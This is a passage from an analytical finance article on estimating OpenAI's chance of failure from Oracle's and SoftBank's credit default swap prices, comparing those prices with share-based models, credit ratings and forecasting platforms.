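Without further assumptions, the price is consistent with any value of D. If Oracle were equally likely to default whether or not OpenAI failed, a and b would both be 27%, and D could be anything from 0 to 100%. But the price does limit the chance that both companies fail to at most 27%, so a confident estimate of a sets a ceiling on D. If Oracle would default in 60% of the cases in which OpenAI fails, OpenAI's chance of failing is at most 0.27 / 0.6, or 45%. Setting a floor requires an assumption about b. If Oracle has a 10% chance of default without an OpenAI failure, D is at least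 19%, even if an OpenAI failure would make Oracle certain to default.

The value of a depends on why OpenAI fails. If its customers move to Anthropic, demand for computing power may hold up, and Oracle could rent its data centres to someone else, which it could not do if demand for AI collapses. If the two causes are equally likely, and Oracle would default in 30% of cases when customers move and 90% when demand collapses, a is 60%. A move to Anthropic is a serious possibility. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.5 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, although 凤凰网 notes that Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners and OpenAI does not.

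The 27% also includes a reward for bearing risk. Of the two corrections from the long-run record, halving the spread reduces it to 15% and subtracting 80 bp reduces it to 22%. With a at 60% and b at 10%, these corrections lower OpenAI's chance of failing from 34% to 10% and 24%, respectively. The formula divides by the gap between a and b, so it magnifies errors in S. With a gap of 50 percentage points, each point of error in Oracle's probability becomes two points in OpenAI's.

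Changes in price have the same problem. The 21 bp rise on December 4 added about 1.3 percentage points to Oracle's implied default probability. If OpenAI's news caused all of it and a and b stayed the same, OpenAI's chance of failing rose by 2.6 points with a 50-point gap between a and b, or by 1.6 points with an 80-point gap.

A second company's price does not settle the matter, because SoftBank adds one equation but two new unknowns, its own a and b. At SoftBank's 39%, assuming a is 80% and b is 20% gives OpenAI a 32% chance of failing, close to the 34% from Oracle. Assuming 70% and 30% gives 22%. An analyst can make the two estimates agree or disagree by choosing the assumptions.

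These prices are still useful to someone who has a view of how much Oracle depends on OpenAI. For example, anyone who thinks OpenAI has a 60% chance of failing within five years must also think either that Oracle would survive most such failures or that Oracle's CDS is much too cheap.

### Failing without a credit event

The formula also needs a definition of failure. Default is of little use here because OpenAI had no debt payments to miss as of the summer. For Oracle's lenders, the relevant failure is OpenAI paying much less for computing power than it promised, and for SoftBank's lenders it is a large fall in the value of OpenAI's shares.

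If OpenAI sold shares at a low price, it would hurt SoftBank and help Oracle. In late 2026, OpenAI was in talks to raise at least $30 billion at a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion to $1.4 trillion. SoftBank's 13% stake would be worth $182 billion at the top of that range. At a valuation of $400 billion, it would be worth $52 billion, less than SoftBank paid for it. OpenAI would have the same $30 billion to spend on computing power in either case. SoftBank's CDS should rise after a sale at the lower valuation, while Oracle's might fall if investors had feared that OpenAI would raise nothing.

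If OpenAI were taken over, the effect on its suppliers would depend on the buyer. A rich company that needed more computing power would be a better customer than OpenAI, but a cloud company with spare data centres might try to get out of the contracts.

OpenAI could also renegotiate. Suppose it had agreed to pay a supplier $300 billion over five years, and the supplier let it spread the payments over ten. Its yearly bill would fall from $60 billion to $30 billion without OpenAI missing a payment. The supplier would still owe the full rent on its buildings and the interest on its bonds, so it could default while OpenAI kept operating. A supplier may accept such terms anyway if the alternative is an empty data centre that brings in no income.

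The size of OpenAI's commitments has been hard to determine. PYMNTS puts the computing deals OpenAI signed in 2025 at $1.4 trillion, more than twice the $665 billion reported in the summer of 2026. The two totals may cover different things, and some of the early announcements may never have become firm contracts.

### Support from shareholders

Shareholders can postpone a failure for years. Those that are also suppliers, such as Amazon and Nvidia in OpenAI's case, have two reasons to do so, since they could lose both their investment and a customer. Amazon also had $15 billion left to provide to Anthropic under a funding agreement, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Fortune (2026) estimated Amazon's stake in Anthropic at $135–160 billion in June, so Amazon has good reason to contribute another $15 billion if that would keep Anthropic going.

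A developer could lose some of this support just when its revenue falls short. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so Anthropic might lose access to part of that money if it missed them.

Financial support also moves risk from the developer to the investor. SoftBank's $10 billion investment in October gave OpenAI more money to pay its suppliers and left SoftBank with less to pay its own lenders. A deal that made OpenAI less likely to default could therefore widen the spread on SoftBank's debt, and someone using SoftBank's CDS to gauge OpenAI's credit risk would wrongly conclude that the risk had risen.

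In October 2026, SoftBank's CDS spread reached its highest level since 2022, when its Vision Fund lost over $24 billion in six months. SoftBank survived that period by selling much of its stake in Alibaba and sharply cutting new investments. Its lenders would welcome the same response today, but OpenAI would lose one of its biggest sources of money.

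## Credit prices compared with shares, ratings and forecasters

Besides credit prices, forecasters can judge Oracle or SoftBank by their share prices, their credit ratings and economists' studies of what thousands of failed companies had in common. Credit prices are useful only if they add something to this other evidence. They seem to add a little, mostly when bad news about a single company is coming. But an uncorrected credit price is a poor estimate of the chance of default. Oracle's implies a 27% chance, and a better estimate is probably nearer 15%.

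### Shares as an option on the company

Merton's 1974 model, which the models behind the credit spread puzzle build on, treats a company's shares as a call option on its assets, meaning the right to buy them at a fixed price on a later date. Suppose a company has to repay $100 billion of debt in one year. If its assets are worth $150 billion by then, the shareholders can repay the debt and keep $50 billion. If the assets are worth only $80 billion, the shareholders can default, leaving the lenders with a loss of $20 billion. The shareholders are in the same position as someone with the right to buy the assets for $100 billion.

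Nobody can observe the market value of all of a company's assets, or how much that value fluctuates. But the value of the shares and their volatility are public, and option-pricing formulas connect them to the two hidden quantities. That gives two equations for two unknowns. Once analysts have solved them, they can calculate the company's distance to default:

DD = [ln(V / D) + (μ − σ²/2) × T] / (σ × √T)

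V is the value of the assets, D is the debt due in T years, μ is the expected yearly growth of the assets and σ is their volatility. The distance, DD, is how many standard deviations the assets would have to fall short of expectations before the company could no longer repay. If asset returns follow a bell curve, the chance of default is the share of the curve more than DD standard deviations below the average.

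Suppose the company's assets are worth $150 billion today, with expected growth of 6% a year and a volatility of 25%. The distance to default is 1.7, which means a 4% chance of default within the year. With an interest rate of 4%, the shares are worth about $54 billion. If the assets then fall by a sixth, to $125 billion, the shares fall by 43%, to $31 billion. The distance to default shrinks to 1.0 and the chance of default rises to 16%. An analyst who sees only the fall in the shares can calculate the rise in default risk from it.

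In practice, analysts estimate the chance of default from how often companies at the same distance from default have failed in the past, not from the bell curve. KMV used this method to arrive at its 1.33% estimate for WorldCom at the end of 2000. An estimate based on actual failures contains no risk premium, so it doesn't need the correction that a CDS price needs.

Estimating how close a company is to default requires the right figure for debt. Oracle's leases that have not yet started total more than twice its debt, so an analyst who ignores them will put the company much further from default than one who counts them.

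### What failed companies had in common

*In Search of Distress Risk* (Campbell, Hilscher and Szilagyi, 2008) tested how well share prices and accounts predict failure. It used monthly data on American listed companies from 1963 to 2003, with 1.7 million company-months and 1,614 failures. It counted a company as failed if the company filed for bankruptcy, received a D rating or left the stock exchange for financial reasons.

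Their best model combined eight characteristics: profits, debt, cash, recent share returns, share volatility, company size, share price, and market value relative to book value. For an otherwise average company, a one-standard-deviation rise in debt relative to assets increased the chance of failure by 156%, and a one-standard-deviation rise in volatility increased it by 64%. A one-standard-deviation rise in profits cut it by 44%, and one in cash cut it by 21%.

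The table compares this model with one that uses only Merton's distance to default. A model that gives every company the average failure rate would score 0, and one with perfect foresight would score 1.

| When the failure occurs | Distance to default alone | Eight characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Next month | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| A year later | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Three years later | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The eight characteristics did nearly twice as well as the distance to default, and adding that distance to them hardly improved the forecasts. Both models lost most of their accuracy when forecasting as little as a year ahead. Debt and recent share returns lost their predictive value fastest, while volatility remained useful three years ahead. Campbell and colleagues compare forecasting over very short horizons to predicting a heart attack when the patient is already falling to the floor. Neither model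 gives much help to a lender deciding on a five-year loan to a data-centre builder.

The sample is also mostly small companies. The typical company about to go bankrupt had a share price below $1, so the results may not apply well to a company of Oracle's size.

Share prices can also understate the risk of distress. From 1981 to 2003, the 1% of shares with the highest estimated risk of failure returned about 16 percentage points a year less than the market. Campbell and colleagues conclude that shareholders had not priced this risk properly. If a failing company's shares are too expensive, the Merton model will underestimate the company's chance of default.

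Bharath and Shumway (2008), in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model*, tested whether analysts need to solve Merton's equations. They built a "naive" predictor that has the same form as the distance to default but doesn't require solving them. It forecast defaults slightly better than the full model. It also did better than a purely statistical model with the same inputs, so Merton's way of combining debt and volatility is useful even if shares are not quite the options he described.

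Bharath and Shumway also compared default probabilities from Merton's model with those implied by CDS and bond prices. After adjusting for ratings and the features of the bonds, they found only a weak correlation. Credit prices therefore contain something that the share-based estimates lack, which could be extra information about default or noise from hedging and illiquidity. Testing which market reacts first to news can help separate the two, because noise in one market should not predict prices in another.

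### Which market moves first?

CDS prices generally react to news before bond prices do. Blanco, Brennan and Marsh (2003), in *An empirical analysis of the dynamic relationship*, studied 33 investment-grade companies in America and Europe in 2001 and early 2002. When a company's CDS price and bond spread diverged, the bond spread usually moved to close the gap, which means the CDS price had reacted to the news first. Among the 27 companies whose two prices stayed close enough together to test this, the CDS market contributed about 80% of the new information.

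A likely reason is that someone who expects a company to weaken can easily buy default protection, but has to borrow the company's bonds to bet against them, which may be expensive or impossible. CDS trades were also larger, with a standard size of $10 million, while bond trades averaged $1.5 million.

Blanco and colleagues also suggest treating the CDS price as a ceiling on the true price of credit risk and the bond spread as a floor. A CDS can cost too much, as happened with the Italian car maker Fiat. In December 2001 Fiat issued an unusual bond that traded far below its other bonds. If Fiat restructured its debts, buyers of protection could hand over this cheap bond and collect its full face value. The gap between Fiat's CDS price and its bond spread jumped from about 9 to 50 bp, although the bond spread barely changed. This distortion should be smaller for Oracle, because standard North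 American contracts no longer cover restructuring.

Whether share prices or CDS prices move first is harder to establish. Acharya and Johnson (2007), in *Insider trading in credit derivatives*, followed 79 North American companies from January 2001 to October 2004. They removed the part of each day's CDS movement that share prices and earlier CDS prices could explain, then tested whether the rest predicted share returns over the next five trading days. For most companies, it did not. But among companies whose CDS later jumped by more than 50 bp in a single day, an unexplained 10% rise in the CDS price was followed by a fall of about 0.5% in the share price.

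The effect appeared only for bad news, and it was stronger for companies that borrowed from more banks. Banks often receive sales forecasts and merger plans before the public does, and Acharya and Johnson think that some of this information reached the banks' trading desks. They quote fund managers at Pimco who complained that the big lenders always seemed to buy protection "at exactly the right moment."

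Investors could not have made much use of this at the time, because Acharya and Johnson identified the troubled companies by what happened to them later. When they used public credit ratings instead, the extra effect was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Even for the fifth of companies with the strongest effect, a typical week's CDS movement predicted a change of only about half a percent in the share price, roughly the cost of trading the shares.

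Hilscher, Pollet and Wilson (2015), in *Are Credit Default Swaps a Sideshow?*, found instead that share returns predicted later CDS movements, but not the reverse. They used a much larger sample of 783 companies from 2001 to 2007, according to Tan's digest of the same title (2016). CDS took up to five trading days to catch up in the daily data and up to four weeks in the weekly data. The lag was longer for companies with few CDS quotes and shorter just after earnings announcements, when traders in both markets were paying attention. Trading CDS is expensive, so people with new information apparently preferred to trade the shares.

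### How both results can be true

The two studies' results may differ because they cover different kinds of news. Acharya and Johnson found that CDS moved ahead of shares only before bad news at companies whose credit was getting worse. An average over hundreds of companies and all kinds of news can show shares leading, even if CDS lead in the few cases that matter most to a lender.

Marsh and Wagner (2016), in *Why is Price Discovery in Credit Default Swap Markets News-Specific?*, tested this idea on 193 American companies with actively traded CDS, from January 2004 to October 2008. Overall, share returns predicted CDS movements at 149 companies, while CDS movements predicted share returns at 12. At the study's significance threshold, chance alone would produce about ten such results.

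They then split each company's price movements into a market-wide part and a company-specific part. For market-wide news, shares led at 173 companies. For company-specific news, shares led at 28 and CDS led at 22, so neither market had much of an advantage. CDS reacted more slowly to good news than to bad.

Marsh and Wagner attribute this pattern to hedging. Banks that buy protection know a lot about their own borrowers but pay less attention to news about the wider economy, so dealers can keep charging them the old price for a while after good economic news, but prefer to raise prices at once after bad news. The lag was longer where hedging demand was probably higher, so Oracle's CDS price may be a little slow to fall when markets recover.

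Later studies give CDS a bigger role. Lee, Naranjo and Velioglu (2018), in *When do CDS spreads lead?*, examined 3,470 occasions from 2001 to 2013 when S&P changed an American company's rating or placed it under review. They found that CDS prices contained information about credit risk that the same companies' shares and bonds did not, and that CDS predicted the company-specific part of share returns. Rubesam and Zimmermann (2025), in *Sideshow or center stage?*, found that CDS influenced shares more than shares influenced CDS. Much of this effect occurred within the same day, though, so the result depends more heavily on their model of which market caused the move.

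The borrower's credit rating may also matter. Lemos (2014), in *Information Content in CDS Spreads for Equity Returns*, found that during periods of turmoil, information flowed from shares to CDS for investment-grade companies and from CDS to shares for junk-rated ones. If that still holds, CoreWeave's CDS are more likely than Oracle's to reflect new information before the company's shares do.

For Oracle, these findings weaken the argument that a price driven by hedging has no forecasting value. One of the loans for its data centres had about 20 arranging banks, and they may hear about construction delays before the public does. But a lead of a few days helps a trader far more than someone estimating the chance of default by 2031. The studies show that CDS prices contain some extra news about individual companies, but they do not test whether the level of a CDS price is a good five-year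 forecast.

### The record of ratings

Rating agencies publish how often the companies in each grade have defaulted, so a rating comes with a default probability that needs no correction for risk premiums. The table shows S&P's five-year default rates. The AAA figure comes from S&P Global and covers 1981 to 2024. In July, Sheridan (2026) reported the other two, which are S&P averages over about 45 years.

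| Rating | Share of companies that defaulted within five years |
|---|---|
| AAA | 0.34% |
| A- | 0.41% |
| BBB- | 2.31% |

Oracle is rated BBB-, and its CDS price implies a chance of default about 12 times the historical default rate for that grade. Sheridan gives the equivalent figure for BBB- in 2019 as 3.44%, which is 50% higher than the latest one.

Over a single year, ratings identify most of the companies that default, largely because those companies are already in obvious trouble. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) counts 145 corporate defaults worldwide in 2024. Of the 130 defaulters rated at the start of the year, 97 were already in the CCC/C category, the lowest before default. Success with such companies is weak evidence that S&P can pick out the one BBB- company in forty that will default within five years. No investment-grade company defaulted in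 2025, but Sheridan notes that one of that year's defaulters had been investment grade a year before defaulting.

Prices can move well before ratings do. In February 2026, five-year CDS on BB-rated technology companies cost about 65 bp more than on BBB-rated ones, according to S&P Global. Protection on the unnamed cloud company, almost certainly Oracle, cost 164 bp, which was 96 bp more than for its BBB peers. Investors were therefore pricing its credit risk roughly like a junk-rated company's, or higher, five months before S&P cut Oracle to BBB-.

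Default statistics and CDS also cover different events. Nearly 60% of the defaults in 2024 were distressed exchanges, which do not by themselves trigger a payout under the standard North American CDS contract. The default record for BBB- companies may therefore overstate how often CDS would have paid out to buyers of protection.

### What forecasting platforms could add

Forecasting platforms collect direct estimates of how likely an event is. On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities and build up a track record. On Polymarket, they buy contracts that pay $1 if the event happens. Forecasters who risk only their reputation have no reason to add a premium for bearing risk, so in principle their probabilities need less correction than a CDS price.

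Long-range questions suit these platforms poorly. Suppose everyone agreed that Oracle had a 27% chance of default within five years. Unless the platform paid interest, traders who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay only 21 cents for a contract that pays $1 in five years if Oracle has defaulted. Readers would take that price for a 21% forecast. A single trader can also move the price in a market with only a few thousand dollars at stake.

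A one-year question avoids some of these problems but makes the probabilities very small. Assuming a constant default rate, Oracle's CDS price implies a 6% chance of default within one year, or 3% after halving. If a forecasting platform gave 3% and Oracle survived the year, that would be little evidence that 3% was a better estimate than 6%.

Forecasting platforms could be more useful for events that CDS don't cover but that might lead to a default. Forecasters could estimate the chance that Oracle's Wisconsin site gets power before mid-2028, or that S&P cuts Oracle to junk by the end of 2027. The answers would arrive sooner, and an analyst could combine them into an estimate of default risk. Any comparison with a CDS price would have to use the same deadline and definition of failure, since "default", "bankruptcy" and "rescue" have very different odds.

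### Correcting Oracle's quote

The starting point is December's quote of 385 bp, which implies a default rate of 6.4% a year, or 27% over five years.

Over the long run, lenders have earned about twice as much in spreads as they lost to defaults, so the simplest correction is to halve the yearly rate. That gives 3.2% a year, or 15% over five years. The table shows how the 15% changes when one assumption changes at a time.

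| Assumption | Five-year default probability |
|---|---|
| Halve the spread, 40% recovery, no hedging demand | 15% |
| Remove no risk premium | 27% |
| Subtract 80 bp instead of halving | 22% |
| 16% recovery | 11% |
| 60% recovery | 21% |
| Take off 70 bp for hedging demand before halving | 12% |
| Take off 146 bp for hedging demand before halving | 9% |

The 70 bp for hedging is the larger estimate of the gap between Oracle's CDS and bond spreads in December. The 146 bp is twice the whole price of protection on Meta and is almost certainly too much.

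The assumed risk premium affects the estimate most, lowering it from 27% if investors want no premium to 15% if they want half the spread. Neither extreme is absurd, because the OECD finds that spreads in 2026 mainly cover expected default losses. The assumed recovery rate matters nearly as much, moving the estimate between 11% and 21%.

With the halving, however, a lender can expect to lose about $9 on every $100 over five years whether recovery is 16%, 40% or 60%, because a lower chance of default goes with a bigger loss in each default. If the risk premium is zero, the expected loss rises to about $16. An investor who only wants to know whether Oracle's bonds pay enough can therefore worry less about recovery than about the premium, but someone who depends on Oracle staying in business needs to think about both.

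With 70 bp of hedging demand and 40% recovery, the estimate is 12% if the premium is half of the remaining spread and 18% if it is a flat 80 bp. If recovery could be from 16% to 60%, the range widens to 9% to 25%. About 15% is a reasonable figure within that range.

The BBB- default record of 2.31% suggests a lower probability. But if Oracle were a typical BBB- company, expected default losses would account for only 28 bp of its 385 bp spread. The other 357 bp would have to come from hedging, illiquidity and a risk premium, but that premium has averaged about 80 bp since 1866. Investors clearly consider Oracle riskier than a typical BBB- company, and its negative free cash flow and enormous lease commitments give them good reason to. Giving the rating's record a quarter of the weight and the corrected price the rest produces a forecast of 12%.

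### Why halving can fail for weaker borrowers

Halving the spread and subtracting 80 bp give the same result for a borrower that pays 160 bp, the long-run market average. The results differ more as a borrower's spread moves further from that average. CoreWeave's November peak of 1,534 bp is roughly what a CCC-rated company would be expected to pay, and it implies a 72% chance of default. Subtracting 80 bp barely lowers that chance, while halving the spread cuts it to 47%.

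A forecaster who halves CoreWeave's spread to estimate expected losses attributes the other 767 bp to something else, and that is nearly ten times the average risk premium. If all of it were profit, investors could expect to earn almost eight percentage points a year more than Treasuries pay, even after defaults. Investors do sometimes find such bargains in a panic, as buyers of AES bonds did in 2002. But when a borrower is likely to fail, expected losses normally account for most of its spread, so a forecaster who automatically halves the default rate may dismiss a correct warning.

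The 47% may still be a good estimate for CoreWeave, as it is close to the even odds suggested by the power and shale busts. In calmer times, the same correction would have produced loss estimates that were far too low. A lender who halved the average junk spread at the end of 1999 would have expected to lose about 7% to defaults over the next three years, but the junk market lost about 22%.
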